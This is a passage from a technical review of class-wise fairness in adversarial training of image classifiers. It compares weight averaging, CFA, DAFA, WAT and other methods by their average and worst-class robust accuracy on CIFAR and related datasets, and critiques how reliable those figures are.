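The two checkpoints have nearly the same average error, but their errors on the hard class are 27.0% and 15.9%. The averaged network has a lower average error than either checkpoint because its boundary is close to the best one, but its error on the hard class is about midway between theirs. If averaging works this way in real networks, it should reliably improve average robustness, but it should improve the worst class only relative to a typical checkpoint, not relative to the one with the lowest error on that class.

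With PGD training, EMA raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 49.6% at the best checkpoint, but worst-class robust accuracy only from 20.1% to 21.3%. The gains with Friendly Adversarial Training were similar, at 2.9 and 1.1 points. With TRADES, the worst class gained more than the average, 2.5 points compared with 1.4. Fair Robust Learning gained just 0.2 points on both measures.

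EMA made worst-class results more repeatable with three of the four methods. Over five runs, it reduced their standard deviation from 1.3 to 0.8 points with PGD training, from 1.3 to 0.5 with Friendly Adversarial Training and from 2.0 to 0.4 with Fair Robust Learning. With TRADES, whose results varied least without EMA, the standard deviation rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.6.

At the best checkpoint, EMA lowered the worst class's accuracy on clean images by two to three percentage points in all four methods, for example from 67.8% to 65.0% with TRADES. At the last checkpoint, it raised that accuracy in all four. The drop may therefore come from which epoch the selection rule picks rather than from averaging itself. When Lee and colleagues added EMA to TRADES without picking a best epoch, the worst class's clean accuracy stayed at about 67%.

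### Admitting only checkpoints that protect every class

In the one-feature example, the hard class would do better if the average left out the first checkpoint. Fairness-aware weight averaging (FAWA), the variant that Wei and colleagues propose, is based on this idea. After each epoch it takes three steps:

1. It attacks a set of validation pictures and computes the robust accuracy of each class.
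2. If the lowest of these accuracies is at least a threshold δ, normally 0.2, it adds the checkpoint to the average as EMA would.
3. Otherwise it leaves the averaged network unchanged.

Training continues from the latest parameters θ whether or not a checkpoint is admitted to the average, so a rejected checkpoint still influences later ones. There is one average for the whole network rather than one per class, and only the admission test distinguishes between classes.

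Rejections also make the average older. If half the checkpoints fail, the same number of admitted checkpoints covers twice as many epochs.

The validation pictures are 2% of each class's training pictures, held out from training. The extra computing time is small. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* timed one epoch at 2.63 minutes for TRADES and 2.75 minutes for the full method of Wei and colleagues, which includes the test.

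The next table compares FAWA with EMA, both without class-specific training settings. Each cell gives average and then worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | No averaging (%) | EMA (%) | FAWA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.7 / 20.1 | 49.6 / 21.3 | 49.3 / 23.1 |
| TRADES | 48.3 / 21.7 | 49.7 / 24.2 | 49.4 / 25.1 |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 45.7 / 17.2 | 48.6 / 18.3 | 48.5 / 19.9 |

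The admission test adds 0.9 to 1.8 points on the worst class and lowers the average by at most 0.3 points. The trade-off is larger in the one-feature example, where admitting only the second checkpoint lowers the hard class's error from 21.0% to 15.9% but raises the average error from 14.6% to 15.9%.

With FAWA, worst-class robust accuracy changed by less than one point from one epoch to the next. The averaging probably explains most of this stability, since each new checkpoint contributes only 15% of the average.

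### How much of CFA's gain comes from averaging?

Wei and colleagues' full method, Class-wise calibrated Fair Adversarial training (CFA), combines FAWA with calibrated margins and, for TRADES, calibrated regularisation. Only the margins and the regularisation change how the network trains on each class. Lee and colleagues reran the parts of CFA on TRADES with a different attack, A³, and averaged five checkpoints after the second cut in the learning rate. The table compares their results with the original ones, again with the average first.

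| Added to TRADES | Wei and colleagues (%) | Lee and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3 / 21.7 | 48.9 / 20.4 |
| EMA | 49.7 / 24.2 | 50.6 / 22.2 |
| FAWA | 49.4 / 25.1 | not tested |
| Calibrated margins and regularisation | 49.2 / 23.8 | 49.8 / 22.6 |
| Both calibrated settings and EMA | not tested | 51.0 / 23.2 |
| Both calibrated settings and FAWA (CFA) | 50.1 / 26.5 | 50.8 / 27.6 |

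In the rerun, CFA gains 7.2 points on the worst class. The calibrated settings contribute 2.2 of these, ordinary averaging 0.6, and the admission test 4.5. The last two make up FAWA, so about 70% of the gain comes from a method that doesn't change how the network trains on any class.

The original figures show the same pattern, though less strongly. FAWA accounts for 2.7 points of CFA's 4.8-point gain if it is added after the calibrated settings and 3.4 if it is added before them, which leaves 2.1 and 1.4 points for the settings. With PGD training, FAWA accounts for between 1.6 and 3.0 points of a 4.3-point gain.

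Weight averaging accounts for even more of CFA's effect on average robustness. CFA raises average robustness by 3.4 points over PGD training, and EMA alone raises it by 2.9. Wei and colleagues stress that CFA, unlike Fair Robust Learning, improves the worst class without lowering the average. But any method that averages its weights can achieve most of CFA's average gain over plain training.

Lee and colleagues' method, DAFA, had an average robust accuracy of 48.4% in this test without weight averaging, more than two points below CFA's. Adding EMA raised the average to 50.6%, almost the same as CFA's, while robust accuracy on the worst class stayed at about 30%, compared with 27.6% for CFA.

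The two groups disagree most about the admission test. It added 0.9 points to TRADES in the original ablation and 4.5 points in the rerun, but only the rerun used the calibrated settings. Adding the test to DAFA gave only 0.5 points more than EMA and lowered the average by 0.6.

The 4.5 points are also less certain than they look. Lee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.04 points for CFA's 27.6%, but one test picture changes a class's accuracy by 0.1 points. Nearly all the checkpoints they measured must therefore have had the same score, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks. The small deviation probably reflects how little an averaged network changes between neighbouring epochs, not how much results vary between training runs. Wei and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.4 points for CFA over five runs.

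CFA also helped some classes that are not the weakest. At the best TRADES checkpoint, it clearly beat EMA on birds, cats, deer and frogs and did slightly worse on horses and ships. These differences partly reflect CFA's calibrated settings, so they can't show which classes the admission test itself favours.

### How reliable is the threshold?

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 2% held out for validation gives 100 images per class. If a class has a true robust accuracy of 20%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The next table gives the chance that the weakest class reaches the 0.2 threshold, assuming every other class does.

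| True robust accuracy of the weakest class (%) | Chance of passing (%) |
|---|---|
| 15.0 | 11 |
| 20.0 | 54 |
| 23.5 | 83 |
| 28.1 | 97 |

The last two rows are the checkpoints from epochs 108 and 110. The test would usually admit both, even though Wei and colleagues use epoch 108 as their example of an unfair checkpoint. It rejects very poor checkpoints fairly reliably, but it can't distinguish average ones from good ones.

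More epochs don't cancel out this error, because the validation pictures stay the same. If the 100 cats happen to be easy, the test will be too lenient throughout training. Comparing each checkpoint with earlier ones on the same pictures might be fairer, since an easy set would raise all their scores.

A fixed threshold also suits some training methods better than others. If the worst class is nearly always above 20%, FAWA admits nearly every checkpoint and is almost the same as ordinary EMA. This may be why it added so little to DAFA, whose worst class is at about 30%. The large gain in the rerun of CFA fits this explanation less well, because the worst class there was already at 22.6% without averaging.

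On CIFAR-100, almost no checkpoints would pass a threshold of 0.2. Zhi and colleagues measured a worst-class robust accuracy of 1% under AutoAttack for both PGD training and TRADES. Even on clean images, the worst class reached only 17% with TRADES. The validation set would also have just ten images per class, so a checkpoint would have to classify at least two images correctly under attack in each of the 100 classes. Even if every class had a true robust accuracy of 25%, the chance of all 100 classes meeting this requirement would be less than one in a billion.

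When Lee and colleagues ran CFA on CIFAR-100, FAWA did worse than plain averaging (EMA). With the calibrated settings, average robust accuracy was 24.2% without averaging, 26.5% with EMA and 23.5% with FAWA, and the worst class stayed below 2% in all three cases. A test that admits too few checkpoints would produce this pattern, though the threshold may not have been 0.2, since they tried several settings on this dataset. On STL-10, EMA and FAWA gave almost identical results, which would happen if the test rejected very few checkpoints.

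For Tiny-ImageNet, Wei and colleagues changed the test to use the average robust accuracy of the weakest fifth of the classes, but they don't give the new threshold. With TRADES, CFA raised that average from EMA's 4.1% to 5.5%, and with PGD training from 4.2% to 5.2%. Pooling 40 classes reduces the noise but doesn't solve the problem of small classes. A class with ten validation pictures and a true robust accuracy of 5% scores zero about 60% of the time, so the weakest fifth will consist largely of classes with no correct answers.

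### Averaging and robust overfitting

EMA reduces the late decline in worst-class robust accuracy but doesn't prevent it, because robust overfitting develops over about a hundred epochs and the average covers only a dozen or so. With PGD training, this accuracy fell from 20.1% at the best checkpoint to 15.5% at the last. With EMA it fell from 21.3% to 18.1%.

Even with FAWA, CFA's worst-class accuracy fell from 24.4% to 20.5% with PGD training and from 26.5% to 21.5% with TRADES. FAWA's test should reject overfitted checkpoints, and the averaged network would have stopped changing if it had, so the test must have continued to admit them. Under PGD training, average accuracy fell less with CFA than with EMA (2.4 points instead of 5.3), though CFA's margins may have contributed to that.

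*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* compared training perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust overfitting is more severe at larger sizes. Networks trained with small perturbations therefore have less overfitting to correct, so weight averaging late in training should matter less for them.

Averaging also takes time to have an effect. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports that two epochs of fine-tuning with CFA raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy on its worst class only from 24.4% to 24.7%. If the decay was still 0.85, the starting network still made up 72% of the average after two updates.

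Later work on averaging has mostly focused on overall robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier findings that averaging reduces robust overfitting and works well when robust accuracy is stable between iterations. Near the best checkpoint, average robust accuracy is stable, but worst-class accuracy fluctuates.

Outside adversarial training, *LT-Soups* (2025) uses averaging to help rare classes in imbalanced data. It merges models trained on subsets with different degrees of imbalance, so some favour the rare classes. Subsampling and merging raised accuracy on rare classes by 6.3 points, whereas EMA improved accuracy only modestly. An adversarial version could merge networks that each protect different classes, instead of relying on a single training run to produce fair checkpoints by chance.

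*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) goes further than FAWA by feeding the average back into training. It studies adversarial training with a one-step attack, which takes less compute. Partway through training, robustness to multi-step attacks can collapse almost to zero, while the network still resists the one-step attack. The EMA stays robust throughout the collapse, so the method resets the network to its EMA whenever validation robustness drops. This prevented the collapse in every run. A drop in the weakest class's robustness could trigger the same reset, but with only 100 validation pictures per class, chance alone would trigger it fairly often.

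## How much average robustness does a gain in the worst class cost?

Most of the methods described so far make the weakest class more robust but slightly reduce average robustness. Plain adversarial training involves a similar choice, because using a single margin for all classes affects both the average and the gap between classes.

### A larger margin raises the average and widens the gap

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 with margins from 4/255 to 16/255. They tested every network at 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual size, and measured disparity by the variance of robust accuracy between classes. The table shows their ResNet-18 results at 16/255, with the spread given as the square root of that variance, in percentage points.

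| Training margin | One-step attack, average (%) | One-step attack, spread | 20-step PGD, average (%) | 20-step PGD, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 29.0 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 8/255 | 39.0 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| 12/255 | 42.0 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 9.9 |
| 16/255 | 42.9 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 11.3 |

The average and the spread rise together under both attacks, and the same trend appears with a ResNet-50, with TRADES and on CIFAR-100. (The results for a third network, a WRN-32-10, look miscopied. For three of the four margins, the one-step figures at 20/255 repeat the PGD figures at 16/255.)

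The spread between classes under PGD grows partly because it starts small. After training at 4/255, nearly all classes have accuracy close to zero, so they can't differ much. But relative to average accuracy, the spread shrinks, from 0.9 to 0.5 times the average.

The results for individual classes are stronger evidence of a trade-off. With a ResNet-50 and the one-step attack, raising the training margin from 4/255 to 16/255 increased robust accuracy on ships from 34.2% to 62.4% and on horses from 39.9% to 51.4%, but reduced it on cats from 12.0% to 7.8% and on deer from 17.5% to 13.7%. In the sweep by Wei and colleagues, hard classes lost robustness only when the training margin exceeded the test margin, but here they lost it before the training margin was that large. The weakness of the one-step attack may explain the difference. Under 20-step PGD, the network trained at 4/255 averaged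 only 3.3% robust accuracy, so its weakest class could lose at most 3.3 points.

Like Xu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues explain the trend with two bell curves, but they allow the classes to differ in frequency as well as spread. They prove that the variance between classes grows with the training margin, up to the test margin, if the class with the larger spread is harder. In the one-feature example from earlier sections, raising the training margin from 0 to 0.5 lowers the average error under attack only from 15.1% to 14.6%, but widens the gap between the classes from 5.6 to 13.7 points.

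The intuitive explanation uses the special case of two equally spread classes, where the gap depends on a constant that is zero when both classes are equally common. This case therefore describes imbalanced data and can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common.

### Fairly Adversarial Training

Their remedy, Fairly Adversarial Training, adds the variance of the class losses to the objective:

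$$\min_\theta\; \bar L+\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-\bar L)^2$$

Here L_k is the loss on attacked pictures of class k, and L̄ is the average over the K classes. Differentiating the objective shows that the penalty works like a loss weight for each class:

$$w_k=\frac1K\big(1+2\lambda(L_k-\bar L)\big)$$

Ma and colleagues recommend a mild setting, λ = 0.1. It gives weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.29 for the invented losses of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 from the section on loss weights. CODAT, which penalises the standard deviation, gives weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 for the same losses at its setting for a ResNet-18.

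The effect is correspondingly small. With a ResNet-18 and a training margin of 16/255, the penalty reduced the spread under 20-step PGD from 11.3 to 10.3 points and raised the average from 22.5% to 22.8%. With a training margin of 8/255, the spread fell from 7.1 to 6.8 points and the average rose by less than 0.1 points. Larger values of λ reduced the variance further but eventually lowered the average. Ma and colleagues do not report variation between runs or the method's worst-class accuracy, and they do not test at the customary perturbation size of 8/255.

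They also present a theorem that the variance between classes limits the difference between training and test loss. The printed proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, so it doesn't establish the theorem, and only the experiments support the penalty.

### A score for the exchange

To compare methods that end up with different averages, Li and Liu combine both changes in a score, ρ. If a baseline has average robust accuracy A and worst-class robust accuracy W, and a method changes them to A′ and W′, then

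$$\rho=\frac{W'-W}{W}-\frac{A-A'}{A}$$

The score ρ is the relative gain in worst-class robust accuracy minus the relative loss in average robust accuracy. For example, Lee and colleagues measured an average of 49.80% and a worst class of 21.31% for TRADES, and 44.68% and 25.84% for Fair Robust Learning, the method of Xu and colleagues. The worst class gained 4.53/21.31 = 0.213 and the average lost 5.12/49.80 = 0.103, so ρ is 0.11. The formula in the DAFA paper has the wrong sign in the second term, which would make ρ 0.32 and give a method a higher score for lowering the average. The paper's tables use the correct sign.

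In ρ, a one-point gain on the worst class offsets a loss of A/W points on the average, so the allowed loss depends on the baseline. It is 2.3 points with the TRADES figures above, but 19 points on CIFAR-100, where TRADES has an average of 25.6% and a worst class of 1.3%. A method could therefore reduce the CIFAR-100 average from 25.6% to about 7% and gain only one point on the worst class, and the two changes would still cancel out in ρ.

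### Five methods on three datasets

Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with four earlier methods, using the A³ attack to measure robust accuracy. All methods used a ResNet-18 except Fair Robust Learning, which used the nearly identical PreAct-ResNet-18. Each cell gives average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent, with ρ in brackets. In the first table, the four earlier methods use their own training schedules.

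| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 1.3 | 31.4 / 7.7 |
| Fair Robust Learning | 44.7 / 25.8 (0.11) | 24.9 / 1.8 (0.33) | 29.0 / 7.9 (−0.05) |
| CFA | 50.8 / 27.6 (0.32) | 23.5 / 1.7 (0.17) | 31.9 / 7.7 (0.01) |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 45.9 / 17.8 (−0.24) | 23.4 / 0.2 (−0.93) | 23.4 / 3.2 (−0.84) |
| WAT | 46.3 / 28.6 (0.27) | 22.7 / 1.9 (0.29) | 27.0 / 6.7 (−0.27) |
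| DAFA | 49.1 / 30.5 (0.42) | 25.1 / 2.3 (0.73) | 30.0 / 10.7 (0.34) |

In the second table, all methods use the 110-epoch schedule that TRADES and DAFA already used, so the results for those two don't change. The scores here are calculated from the accuracies, because the printed score for Balance Adversarial Training on CIFAR-10 (−0.19) doesn't match them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
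|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Robust Learning | 47.6 / 26.5 (0.20) | 24.4 / 1.3 (−0.05) | 28.3 / 8.5 (0.00) |
| CFA | 48.3 / 27.0 (0.24) | 24.7 / 1.1 (−0.23) | 31.4 / 7.9 (0.03) |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 45.9 / 17.6 (−0.25) | 22.8 / 0.1 (−1.01) | 24.0 / 3.6 (−0.77) |
| WAT | 47.0 / 28.8 (0.30) | 23.7 / 1.9 (0.38) | 28.5 / 7.9 (−0.07) |

DAFA has the best worst-class figure in every column of both tables, and its average on CIFAR-10 falls by less than a point. The shared schedule is DAFA's own, which may help it. But DAFA also did better than Fair Robust Learning under Fair Robust Learning's schedule, with 48.0% and 29.1% against 44.7% and 25.8%.

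WAT comes closest to DAFA on CIFAR-10. Under the shared schedule, DAFA's accuracy is 1.7 points higher on the worst class and 2.1 points higher on average. Each worst-class result has a standard deviation of more than a point, while the averages vary much less, so DAFA's smaller loss in average accuracy is better established than its higher worst-class accuracy.

Changing the schedule nearly doubled the score of Fair Robust Learning on CIFAR-10, mostly because its average robustness rose by three points. The change also turned CFA's small gain in average robustness into a loss.

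### Where other comparisons disagree

Li and Liu, and Zhi and colleagues, tested some of the same methods on CIFAR-10 with the same networks and AutoAttack. Each cell again gives the average robustness, then that of the worst class.

| Network | Method | Li and Liu (%) | Zhi and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.6 / 21.7 | 49.5 / 24.5 |
| | Fair Robust Learning | 45.9 / 26.1 | 46.1 / 26.4 |
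| | WAT | 46.0 / 30.1 | 46.8 / 30.9 |
| | CODAT | not tested | 46.6 / 32.3 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 51.2 / 20.9 | 52.2 / 27.7 |
| | Fair Robust Learning | 49.0 / 28.6 | 49.4 / 27.4 |
| | WAT | 49.1 / 30.7 | 50.1 / 30.3 |
| | CODAT | not tested | 50.2 / 33.4 |

The two groups report similar results for Fair Robust Learning and WAT, but not for TRADES, the baseline. On the WRN-34-10, their worst-class figures for TRADES differ by almost seven points. As a result, WAT has a ρ of 0.43 in one comparison and 0.05 in the other, although its accuracies are nearly the same in both. Fair Robust Learning improves worst-class accuracy over TRADES by 7.7 points in the first comparison and slightly reduces it in the second.

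The baseline matters just as much for the fairness elasticity coefficient, a score that Zhi and colleagues propose. The coefficient equals e^ρ, with plain PGD training as the baseline. CODAT's coefficient on the ResNet-18 is 2.03, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.71. With TRADES as the baseline, the same network has a ρ of 0.26.

Results for Fair Robust Learning also vary. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, 80 epochs of the method brought a TRADES-trained WRN-34-10 to 35.4% on the worst class, seven or eight points more than in the table. Two epochs of Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning matched that figure with an average 2.5 points higher, so in this comparison the newer method's advantage is that it sacrifices less average robustness.

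On a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained from scratch, Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning and the spectral penalty from the same paper both beat CODAT's result on the almost identical ResNet-18, by about one to three points on the average and on the worst class. The comparison is loose, however, because *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* uses weight averaging when training from scratch and CODAT doesn't. On STL-10, WAT raised the worst class from 9.0% to 11.6% over TRADES in the tests by Zhi and colleagues. Lee and colleagues found a smaller gain under WAT's own schedule, from 5.1% to 6.7%, and almost none under the shared one. (WAT's score of −0.27 in the first of their tables is negative because the baseline there is TRADES under the shared schedule.)

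### Does the average have to fall?

A method can improve both the worst class and the average, as CFA did under its own schedule, because training doesn't reach the lowest average error that the network's architecture allows. If it did, any change that protected the worst class better would leave the average unchanged or make it worse.

TRADES with ordinary weight averaging is a fairer baseline for CFA, which also averages weights. Even against that baseline, CFA improved the worst class by more than five points without lowering average robustness. But average accuracy on clean, unperturbed pictures was 79.8% with CFA and 84.0% with the averaged TRADES network. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show this loss.

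DAFA with weight averaging avoided most of that loss, with an average clean accuracy of 83.2%. Compared with the averaged TRADES network, it gained nearly eight points on the worst class, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point and average robustness didn't fall. The spectral penalty also raised the worst class without lowering average robustness in most of the original paper's tests. These results are good evidence that the losses of WAT and Fair Robust Learning, often two to five points on average, aren't inevitable.

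CFA did less well under the shared schedule of Lee and colleagues, where its average robust accuracy was 1.5 points below TRADES and its clean accuracy fell to 76.8%. The short schedule may be the reason, because it cuts the learning rate at epoch 100 and the measurements start at about epoch 106. With the usual decay of 0.85 per epoch, checkpoints from before the cut would still make up a fifth to two fifths of the averaged network.

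Even when a trade-off exists, the first few points gained in the worst class lower average robustness only slightly. In the one-feature example, reducing the hard class's error under attack from 21.5% to 18.5% adds 0.3 points to the average error, and reducing it further to 15.9% adds another 0.9. The pattern is similar for DAFA on CIFAR-10, where the first 9.2 points gained in the worst class lower average robustness by 0.7 points, and the next 1.5 lower it by about the same amount again.

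The average also understates the other classes' losses because it includes the worst class's gain. If cats are the weakest class both before and after DAFA, their 9.2-point gain adds 0.9 points to the ten-class average. The other nine classes must then lose an average of about 1.9 points for the ten-class average to fall as it did.

### How precise is a worst-class figure?

On CIFAR-100, DAFA raises accuracy in the weakest class from 1.33% to 2.33%, with standard deviations of 0.94 and 0.47 points. Each class has only 100 test images, so this is a gain of one correct image, averaged over five checkpoints from each of three runs. Yet ρ is 0.73, well above the 0.42 on CIFAR-10, where DAFA gained 92 images out of 1,000.

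On CIFAR-100, changing only the training schedule varied plain TRADES's worst-class accuracy between 1.0% and 2.0%, a difference as large as the gain from DAFA. DAFA led TRADES by 0.6 to 1.0 points under the schedules of Fair Robust Learning, CFA and Balance Adversarial Training, so it probably helps slightly, but the differences are too small to rank methods by. In the AutoAttack tests by Zhi and colleagues, every method classified one or two images of the weakest class correctly. That one-image difference accounts for most of the gap between CODAT's coefficient of 2.81 and WAT's 1.19.

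Measured worst-class accuracy is biased downwards, because taking the minimum favours classes that scored low by chance. If a network had a true robust accuracy of exactly 25% on all 100 classes, its measured worst-class accuracy with 100 test images per class would still be about 15% on average. With ten classes at 50% and 1,000 images each, it would be about 47.6%.

This bias is larger for methods that make the hard classes equally robust. If bird, cat, deer and dog all average 30% but vary independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of the four will average 27.9%. If one class averaged 30% and the others were well above it, the lowest would average 30%. Averaging each class over several runs before taking the minimum would reduce the bias.

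The choice of checkpoint affects the baseline's results as well as the new method's. Papers report worst-class accuracies from 20.7% to 25.9% for TRADES on a ResNet-18 or PreAct-ResNet-18. The highest comes from Zhao and colleagues, who consider worst-class accuracy when choosing a checkpoint. For a new method that reaches 30%, the relative gain would be 45% over the lowest baseline and 16% over the highest. Lee and colleagues averaged late checkpoints for most methods, but for Fair Robust Learning they reported the result with the highest worst-class accuracy, which should favour that method.

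The choice of attack can change which method has the higher worst-class accuracy. With 100-step PGD, Zhi and colleagues measured a worst-class accuracy of 32.3% for CFOL, which shows hard classes more often, and 28.5% for TRADES. With AutoAttack, CFOL fell to 22.1% and TRADES only to 24.5%. In Li and Liu's tests, WAT still led TRADES under the stronger attack, but its lead shrank from 11.4 points to 8.4.

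### Worst class, variance or weakest tenth?

Variance is calculated from every class, so a chance low result in one class affects it less than it affects the minimum. But a network that is equally bad on all classes has zero variance. Li and Liu show a milder form of this problem with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard gradient-based method.

| Method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | Spread between classes (points) |
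|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.4 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Fair Robust Learning | 47.5 | 28.1 | 13.1 |
| Error-based weights of Benz and colleagues | 41.6 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| WAT | 47.6 | 33.3 | 12.1 |

The weights of Benz and colleagues produce by far the smallest variance between classes, but WAT is more robust both on average and on the worst class. Choosing by variance would therefore select the network that is less robust on both measures.

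Variance also depends heavily on the gap between two groups of classes. Zhi and colleagues found that the class accuracies of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 cluster around 23% and 60% under AutoAttack. With TRADES, they cluster around 27% and 64%. Lowering the upper group reduces the variance just as well as raising the lower one.

The worst-class figure is most relevant when an attacker can choose the class, as with traffic signs. On datasets with many classes, it depends on too few test images to compare methods reliably. Averaging the weakest tenth of the classes helps because it uses more images, 1,000 instead of 100 on CIFAR-100. The increase from 3.7% to 5.6% that Zhao and colleagues report for adaptive temperatures on this measure amounts to 19 images. However, an average over ten classes can hide a class with no protection at all.

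The weakest tenth still includes classes that scored low on the test only by chance. Researchers could avoid this by using half the test images to identify the weakest classes and the other half to measure their accuracy.

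## Do the findings hold for other data, larger models and other kinds of training?

Most of the evidence so far comes from a ResNet-18, or a close variant, trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Fewer tests use other models or datasets, and most of those cover a single method.

### Larger networks

Lee and colleagues found that DAFA also helps on a WRN-28, where it raised the worst class from 26.2% to 34.2%. This gain of 8.0 points is close to the 9.2 points on the ResNet-18 and 9.4 on the PreAct-ResNet-18. Using a larger network doesn't close the gap between the worst class and the average by itself. With plain TRADES, the gap is about 28 points on both the WRN-28 and the ResNet-18, and the WRN-28's average is 54.0%.

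The next table shows what each part of DAFA does on the WRN-28, including its effect on clean accuracy.

| Added to TRADES | Average clean accuracy (%) | Worst-class clean accuracy (%) | Gain in worst-class robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7 | 72.0 | – |
| Loss weights | 85.6 | 73.1 | 4.1 |
| Margins | 85.1 | 71.8 | 2.6 |
| Both | 84.9 | 70.9 | 8.0 |

On the ResNet-18, the full method raised the worst class's clean accuracy by about two points. On this larger network, the method lowered it by one point, which is no more than the standard deviation of these figures. The larger margins may reduce clean accuracy more on a bigger network, but one experiment isn't enough to tell.

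DAFA also helps networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation. On the ResNet-18, it raised worst-class robust accuracy from 20.7% to 28.3% but lowered average clean accuracy from 81.3% to 80.1%.

### More classes

Wei and colleagues tested their full method, CFA, on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18. They averaged the weakest fifth of the classes because each class has only 50 test images. Each cell gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack, then the accuracy for the weakest fifth.

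| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 20.2 / 3.6 | 14.9 / 1.6 |
| PGD training with EMA | 21.8 / 4.2 | 17.4 / 3.9 |
| PGD training with CFA | 22.4 / 5.2 | 19.9 / 4.8 |
| TRADES | 20.9 / 3.7 | 18.8 / 3.4 |
| TRADES with EMA | 21.6 / 4.1 | 19.9 / 3.8 |
| TRADES with CFA | 22.3 / 5.5 | 21.2 / 5.2 |

CFA beats ordinary weight averaging on both measures at both checkpoints. The gains are in the same direction as on CIFAR-10, but they are tiny. The weakest fifth of classes has 2,000 test pictures, so a gain of 1.4 points is 28 pictures. Wei and colleagues do not report variation between runs for this dataset, and they did not test the margins and regularisation without the averaging.

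Adversarial training also widens the differences between classes on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-50 for ten epochs with PGD training at ε = 0.03, just under 8/255. The standard deviation of clean error between classes rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points. With 50 pictures per class, chance accounts for only about 6 points of that spread. Wrong labels don't explain the increase either, because the spread also rose on a re-annotated version of the test set, from 12.8 to 15.2 points.

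The remedy, which is the same for every class, adds an entry to each training label to mark the picture as transformed, and gives that entry 3% of the label's weight. Error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the spread between classes barely changed, from 15.8 to 15.3 points.

The fall in average error is hard to believe because it implies a robust accuracy of 67%, whereas a larger ResNet in the RobustBench ranking reaches 38% at about half the perturbation size. The attack may be raising the loss by raising the probability of the extra entry, which would leave the order of the ordinary classes unchanged. AutoAttack might have exposed such a failure, but Amerehi and Healy did not run it.

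### Do stronger models still have a gap?

The GF-Score of Shah and colleagues, published in April 2026, allows a comparison across many finished models because it needs no attack. For a picture x with correct label y, it computes

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),\,0\Big\}$$

where p_j(x) is the network's output for class j, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the network gives a cat picture 0.60 for cat and 0.30 for dog, the score is 1.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.38. A misclassified picture scores zero. The score of a class is the average over its pictures.

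Shah and colleagues then measure the differences between classes in several ways, including the gap between the best and worst class and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It equals half the average difference between two classes' scores, divided by the average score.

Dog was the weakest class in the four CIFAR-10 models where cat was not. Car was the strongest class in ten of the 17 models. The next table averages the results for the five models with the highest RobustBench accuracy and the five with the lowest.

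| Models | Average score | Gap between best and worst class | Gini coefficient | Worst-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most robust | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Five least robust | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Whether more robust models are less fair depends on whether one measures absolute or relative differences between classes. Shah and colleagues conclude from the wider gap that robustness and fairness are in tension, but the more robust models also have a lower Gini coefficient, and their worst class scores three times as high. The five ImageNet models show the same pattern. As RobustBench accuracy rises from 25% to 38%, the gap grows slightly, from 1.13 to 1.23, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

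Four of the CIFAR-10 models are easier to compare because they come from one research group and differ in network size or in the source of their extra training images.

| Network | Extra pictures | RobustBench accuracy (%) | Cat score | Car score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | generated | 75.9 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| WRN-28 | generated | 78.8 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| WRN-70 | generated | 80.4 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
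| WRN-70 | real | 82.3 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

A larger network raises the scores for both cats and cars, but the cat score stays at about 40% of the average. Adding more real images raises that share to 61%. More real data seems to help the weakest class in particular, though it doesn't close the gap.

These scores depend heavily on how confident a network is, so they should be interpreted cautiously. One model with a RobustBench accuracy of 74.5% has an average score of 0.11, while another with 72.9% has 0.49. The model Shah and colleagues call the fairest has a gap of only 0.11, but its average score is just as low.

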